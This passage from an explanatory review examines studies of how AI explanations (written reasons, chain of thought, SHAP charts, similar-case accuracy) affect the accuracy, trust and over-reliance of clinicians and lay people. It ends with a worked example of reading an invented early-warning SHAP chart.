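Explanations did not clearly help the physicians. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, and on average they did, but the margin of error for the 8.1-point difference ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation.

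Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong know better when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in primary care than naming the disease.

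### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, using a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed each diagnosis in their own words.

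One group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions in order, with a short justification for each. The chain of thought led to one diagnosis.

| | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (margin of error) |
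|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first condition, 80% for all five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the chain of thought was clearly better than no AI. It was also 7.2 points better than the standard output, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that this is because radiologists can check step-by-step reasons, which helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* also says that the steps made errors easier to recognise. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, which the researchers count as following its advice.

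| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the chain of thought followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those shown the list of five, but about as many as those shown the standard output, which contained almost no reasons to check. The trial is therefore good evidence that the list encouraged over-reliance, but weak evidence that step-by-step reasons helped people catch errors.

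The second row also casts doubt on the idea that radiologists were checking GPT-4's steps. If they had been, wrong steps should have made them hesitate even when the diagnosis was right. Instead, they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were wrong than when the steps were correct. They may have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid less attention to the steps.

The gain may also have come from better advice. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it got one more case in 20 right than with the standard output, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two further analyses. In the first, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and accuracy was still higher with the chain of thought. In the second, they kept only the cases in which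 GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was then 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the list, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

The list's poor result is surprising because doctors routinely reason by comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so the reader stops looking for others. They cite psychological research in which people shown a fault tree, a diagram of what might be wrong with a machine, tended to overlook causes that the diagram left out.

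### Why the dermatology and radiology results differ

The two studies conflict less when both use no AI as the baseline. Against that baseline, radiologists gained 12.2 points from the chain of thought, and primary care physicians gained 17.7 from written explanations. The results still differ on whether giving reasons helps more than giving the diagnosis alone. Adding reasons raised the radiologists' score by 7.2 points and lowered the physicians' by 8.1, but both estimates are so imprecise that a true benefit of 1 to 4 points would be consistent with either study.

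If the difference is real, expertise could explain some of it, because a reader has to know enough to disagree with an explanation to use it as a check. The radiologists were working in their own field, and those without AI were right 77.6% of the time on the cases in the stricter analysis. The primary care physicians had an average of six years in practice and were working outside their specialty, on a task where they were nearly always wrong without help.

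The explanations also differed in what a reader could verify. GPT-4's steps for the radiologists cited features of the scan, the patient's symptoms and reasons for excluding other diseases. If a step mentions calcium in the wall of a liver cyst, a radiologist can look for it on the scan. The physicians and lay people had only a photograph, with no age or medical history, and the explanations they read relied on judgements such as whether a border is irregular.

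The two studies also produced the text differently. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis, so it argued for the wrong disease whenever that model was wrong. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote out the steps towards its own diagnosis, which may have improved the diagnosis, whereas GPT-4V's text could not change the one it was given. The hint experiments with language models showed why neither kind of text is guaranteed to be faithful.

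Wrong predictions did clear harm in the Michigan trial but no measurable harm among the primary care physicians. The difference in baseline accuracy, 73.0% in Michigan and 11.5% among the primary care physicians, probably explains much of this. The Michigan clinicians also received more bad advice, since half of the predictions they saw came from a biased model, while the dermatology AI was wrong in about one case in five.

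### Trust rises more reliably than safety

Many studies of explanations ask clinicians how much they trust the AI instead of testing what they do when it is wrong. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety. Explanations improved it in two, worsened it in two, and had mixed effects or none in the other two.

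More trust is an improvement only if clinicians previously trusted the model too little. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it provided text explanations and marked regions of the image. Both effects would be welcome with a good model but would make matters worse with one like the Michigan team's age detector.

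*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. It uses the term cognitive deference for giving the AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and notes that this can be right. In the Munich trial, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so more deference would have raised their average accuracy on those cases.

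Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to which explanations work. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, but their accuracy differed between formats. The review describes one study in which clinicians often misjudged how well they understood six kinds of output. In another study it describes, more complex explanations reduced understanding.

Predictions can also help a great deal without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions alone cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. If a study compared explained predictions only with no AI, this improvement would look like an effect of the explanations.

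Some clinicians test an AI system before they trust it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians could click through from a prediction to the evidence behind it. Their confidence rose because they could verify that evidence, but it collapsed when they found attributions that made no medical sense. They also didn't trust the model when a diagnosis depended on physical signs or how the patient felt, because it had no access to either.

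This kind of testing works well for catching obvious faults, such as the asthma effect in the pneumonia model. But the clinicians learned from a disagreement with the AI only when they already found its reasons plausible. Otherwise, they dismissed new findings as the algorithm's errors. A reader who judges by plausibility will reject a true but surprising finding and accept a shortcut that looks reasonable, such as linking old age to a high risk of pneumonia.

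### Who judges first

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before examining the patient may never form an independent one. To study this, Xu and colleagues had people make their own judgement first in half of the conditions and see the AI's first in the other half. People who saw the AI's judgement first then judged the same picture again with the AI's output hidden.

By the second judgement, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The gap was half a point for lay people and 2 points, plus or minus about 7, for physicians. Since the AI was usually right, these averages could hide harm in the few cases where it was wrong. The researchers report that seeing the AI's output first led both groups to do worse in those cases.

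Seeing the AI first also increased the share of people classed as deferential. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The Columbia article presents this as the weak point in the physicians' firewall, but with 153 physicians across eight conditions, 19 points amounts to only three or four people.

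The case for judging first is therefore plausible but not well established, and judging first has a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Both findings could arise because an early suggestion influences a doctor more, which is good when it is right and bad when it is wrong. The better order then depends partly on how often the AI errs and how serious those errors are.

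Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. If the two agree, a short explanation is enough. If they differ, the system could show more evidence, including features that count against its prediction, and it could call for a second doctor when the first has switched to the AI's diagnosis. Recording the first diagnosis would also let a hospital count how often doctors switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and how often they did the reverse.

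Zewe's article suggests that the AI should point out other conditions to consider after the doctor makes a first guess. This resembles the list of five conditions that led radiologists to follow wrong advice most often. A list might do less harm to someone who already has a diagnosis in mind, but neither study tested showing one after a first guess.

Judging first protects lay people less, since they have little knowledge to base a first judgement on. Xu thinks that health software for the public should sometimes tell users not to rely heavily on its answer, and should help them bring a doctor observations and questions rather than a verdict. The preprint also suggests showing the public similar photographs instead of fluent text, because comparing pictures takes more active thought. In the experiment, however, similar photographs made wrong predictions slightly more harmful than no explanation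 did. Showing harmless moles alongside melanomas would at least give people evidence that could count against the prediction.

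## How people learn to read attributions

Doctors and lay people might read explanations better after practising with a model. Baer and colleagues tested this in their forward simulation study with 200 participants. Each picture showed a wandering line to which the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), and the simulated classifier used only that feature to assign the class. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so they also had to look at the shape of the line under the colour.

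The researchers made heatmaps less correct by sliding the coloured region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 lines, learning the classifier's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Described the right pattern |
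|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct was inconclusive, because the margin of error ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

With fully correct heatmaps, individual scores varied widely around the average. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which a guesser would do less than once in 100 attempts, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Shifting the heatmap sideways may lower scores this much because the colour then covers mainly one side of a peak or valley. The left side of a peak and the right side of a valley both rise, and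 the researchers chose the direction of the shift at random, so someone who had learned that a rising line means class A would be right only about half the time.

The group that saw fully correct heatmaps was reliably more accurate than chance from the seventh practice line onwards. The other groups never reached that level during practice, so 20 rounds of feedback did not make up for a misplaced heatmap. But every participant received both feedback and a heatmap, so the study cannot show how much either one adds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes forward simulation experiments on image classifiers in which one group received no explanations. People who had trained with uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people who had trained with none.

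Some participants seem to have misunderstood the format. When asked for the pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, writing, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas. A tutorial could teach readers to look at the data under the colour as well.

### Predicting well without understanding

Of the 23 people who predicted accurately from fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. The other 11 may have learned a working habit without knowing why it worked, or they may have known the pattern but been unable to describe it.

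Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the groups with 70% and 55% correctness, their accuracy was close to chance, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Their ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only in the fully correct group, and mainly among those who predicted well. If a hospital asks its staff whether they understand a model's explanations, it will therefore probably miss those who misread them.

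*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who received no explanations, explanations without useful content, or explanations they could act on. Between practice and the test, average errors fell from 3.23 to 2.87 with no explanations, from 3.36 to 3.05 with empty ones, and from 2.95 to 2.52 with actionable ones. Since errors fell even without explanations, much of the improvement probably came from practice alone. Satisfaction with the practice did not differ significantly between the groups.

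The classifier in Baer and colleagues' study was always right, so participants never had to notice that it was using a shortcut. The researchers suggest separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether its explanations are correct, to test whether people recognise flawed reasoning when an explanation shows it accurately.

### Common misreadings

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation for a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when they needed something an explanation did not contain, they often invented a plausible answer instead of recognising that the information was missing.

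A typical error is to misread the sign. Suppose a high card balance lowers an applicant's score, so the chart gives it −0.12. Someone who takes the minus sign to mean "too low" will conclude that the applicant should raise her balance, which would make a refusal more likely. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they look simple, but people can read them correctly only if they know details that aren't on the chart. Giving people access to more explanations, through a dashboard or a chat assistant, did not reliably correct the errors.

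Specialists make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and additive-model charts and surveyed 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and classed 42.5% of them as making problematic interpretations. One example was the advice to choose features with positive average SHAP scores because they have positive effects. This reasoning fails even in a linear model, where every feature's average score is zero if the reference is the average of the same data, however strong the feature's effect. A positive average therefore reflects how the people being scored differ from the reference, and does not show that the feature raises the outcome.

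Even a readable model can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. People who could see the weights of a two-feature model better predicted its output. But seeing the weights also made people worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

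### Tests of instruction and prompts to think

Many studies teach all their participants to read explanations, which is sensible but means they don't test whether the teaching helps. In *CoAX* (2026), a forward simulation study, everyone completed a tutorial, answered screening questions and practised with feedback. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, everyone took an interactive tutorial on the curves of additive models.

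Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared written guidance on reading a model's curves with a chat assistant. They trained an additive model on too little data, so it made visible errors, such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. After a tutorial, 42 people practised on 16 examples with feedback. One group could consult the guidance while practising, and the other could question the assistant. Both groups then took a test without help.

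| | Written guidance | Chat assistant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 97.9 | 100.7 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 47% | 50% | 20% by guessing |
| Regions of large error identified | 31% | 34% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups did better than the model, though the apartment study might suggest otherwise. The researchers had told them that the model was imperfect, half of the practice examples exposed its errors, and most people know that few cyclists like strong wind. However, no group worked without the model, so participants may have done just as well by relying on common sense. There was also no group without help, and with only 42 people, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points in understanding.

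Xuan and colleagues' second study provides better evidence that correcting readers helps. They built a chat assistant that detects when a question goes beyond what the current chart can show. The assistant explains why the reader's conclusion does not follow and supplies an explanation that answers the question. In an online experiment with 316 people, it made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, both for SHAP charts and for curves that show how the output changes with one feature.

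These two experiments from 2026 are limited evidence for training. They tested forms of assistance within a single session, not a course, and neither followed professionals back to their own work. User tests in general are less common than titles and abstracts suggest. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) included a final check of 274 papers that had seemed to include an evaluation with users, and found no user study in 84 of them.

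Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs of this kind with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others did. A hospital that chooses the display its staff like best may therefore choose one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

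### Reliability on similar cases

A reader also needs to know how often the model is right about cases like the one at hand. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people who judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

To measure how reliable the AI was on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to separate its correct predictions from its errors. Each end point of the tree grouped similar people, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for that group next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

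| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% that someone would get by accepting every prediction. Overall accuracy doesn't help a person decide which eight predictions to reject. Still, there is only weak evidence that similar-case accuracy is the better figure to show, because the two groups differed by just 1.9 points, well within the margin of error.

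The researchers had chosen the eight errors so that the confidence and similar-case figures were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw the prediction alone, both groups were less likely to follow the wrong prediction when the figures were low and more likely to follow it when they were high. High confidence scores multiplied the odds of following it by 2.8, and high similar-case accuracy multiplied them by 1.9. Someone who would otherwise follow 80% of such predictions would then follow about 92% or 88%, respectively.

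*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) apparently describes the same experiment and recommends similar-case figures for physicians, calling them especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results do not support this claim well, since people who saw the figures followed wrong but confident predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed them somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. The participants were also lay people judging incomes, so the experiment did not test the effect on physicians.

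### Experience and conflicting explanations

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Two of the 14 said that experience changes the need for explanations. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed them more because they were still learning. Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new to its users, and less once they have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but each clinician gave opinions in a single interview, so the study did not observe anyone's needs change.

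The clinicians also saw a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the methods identified different main factors. For another, both identified the factor that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently. Most clinicians did not mind the conflict as long as the prediction was accurate. One doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence can support the same conclusion.

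That view is reasonable when the alert is correct, as both alerts in the interviews were. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, and a conflict between two explanations might be the first sign that the model has gone wrong. Twelve of the 14 also said that they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. Like the portfolio manager who picks the explanation that fits her intuition, they could trust the more plausible explanation instead of the more faithful one.

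### What different readers need to know

Developers need to know which reference the software uses, how it fills in unknown features and which features overlap, because each of these can change the scores even when the model stays the same. They should also test whether readers draw the right conclusions, which a satisfaction survey won't show.

They can then write down what a reader may conclude. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching such instructions to each explanation. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old that she would get a loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She might save for two years, assuming that $15,000 would be just as good and that turning 34 makes no difference. With a complex model, both assumptions might be wrong. One example card says that the advice holds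 for any savings above 100 German marks, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and warns that a change of job could alter the decision. The researchers worked out the mathematical guarantees behind the cards, but their listed contributions do not include a test with readers.

A physician or technician needs to know what the model predicts, what it compares the case with and how reliable it has been on similar cases. She doesn't need to know the Shapley formula. She can also point out things the developer doesn't know, such as that a reading is wrong or that a drug explains it.

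General knowledge of AI may help too, but the evidence is weak. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found that explanations significantly improved HR managers' ratings of a recruiting system only if the managers had at least moderate AI literacy. The difference between groups was small, with gains of 0.2 to 0.3 points for managers with low literacy and roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for those with high literacy. The managers were also rating the system's quality, so their ratings do not show who understood the explanations.

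Lay people need the conclusion in words more than they need a chart. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), even some of the experts consulted about explanations under the GDPR struggled with a SHAP plot, and one called it "too difficult for me". An applicant refused a loan mainly needs to know which values the lender used (so that she can correct any errors), whether changing them would alter the decision, and how to dispute it.

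### Reading one SHAP chart

Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk that a patient on a general ward will trigger the early-warning alarm within eight hours. The reference is an average ward patient, whose risk is 6%. This patient's risk is 34%, and the chart divides the 28-percentage-point difference among five features. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
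| Breathing rate | 26 per minute | +12 |
| Oxygen saturation | 91% | +9 |
| Days in hospital | 11 | +5 |
| Age | 71 | +4 |
| Heart rate | 88 per minute | −2 |

The physician should first note how ill she thinks the patient is, a habit that Buçinca and colleagues' results support. She can then work through the seven questions in the table, which shows how much support each one has from the experiments in this and earlier sections. Nobody has tested the seven questions together.

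| Question | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| What does the model predict? | None with readers |
| What is the reference? | None with readers, but calculations show that scores depend on it |
| What does the sign mean? | Correcting readers helped them recognise unsupported conclusions |
| Which features overlap? | None with readers, but calculations show that overlap affects the scores |
| What is missing? | Interviews only |
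| What would test the explanation? | In computer tests, SHAP scores were a poor guide to how small changes affect the output |
| When should one withhold action? | Similar-case figures helped people reject wrong predictions, but only when the figures were suitably low |

The model predicts an alarm and does not diagnose pneumonia or estimate the risk of death, so the physician can't use the chart to determine which illness to treat. The training data also reflect the care that past patients received, as the asthma patients' records did.

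The reference matters most for the oxygen reading. If the patient has chronic lung disease, 91% may be normal for her, and the reading would score zero if the reference patient had the same saturation. The physician should therefore compare the reading with the patient's earlier ones.

The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction relative to the reference, so the +12 does not mean that slowing the patient's breathing would help her. An opioid would slow it and could lower the predicted risk while putting her in more danger. Similarly, the −2 for heart rate does not necessarily mean that it protects her. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that a feature can get a negative score without lowering the outcome, because the model uses it to correct another feature, as with the weight of the empty crate.

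Fast breathing and low oxygen often have the same cause, so the two scores are not independent warnings. The physician can read them together as about +21 for breathing problems, without giving much weight to how the software split that total between them.

Next, she should look for what the chart leaves out. A drug that slows the heart could explain the heart rate of 88, in which case the reading is less reassuring than its score suggests. The chart also omits confusion, pain and whether the patient is receiving oxygen. In Rahman's interviews, nine clinicians wanted information such as medical history, and ten wanted data such as trends over time. A breathing rate that has risen from 16 to 26 since morning is more worrying than one that has been 26 all week.

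The quickest test is to count the patient's breaths for a full minute and move the oxygen sensor to a warm finger. If the true breathing rate is 18, the physician can enter it and rerun the model. Subtracting 12 from 34 could give the wrong answer, for the same reason subtracting vibration's score did for the pump.

Whether to withhold action depends on the action. Visiting the patient is easy and safe, so the alert justifies a visit even if the chart makes no sense. Moving her to intensive care or starting a risky drug should wait until the examination supports it, unless she is plainly deteriorating, in which case the physician doesn't need the chart. The physician should be especially cautious if a main reading was wrong or if the model has done badly on similar patients. For example, if only 5 of 50 similar patients with a predicted risk near 34% went on to trigger the alarm, the model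 probably overstates this patient's risk. A low predicted risk also needs checking, and it does not justify cancelling a visit to a patient who looks ill.
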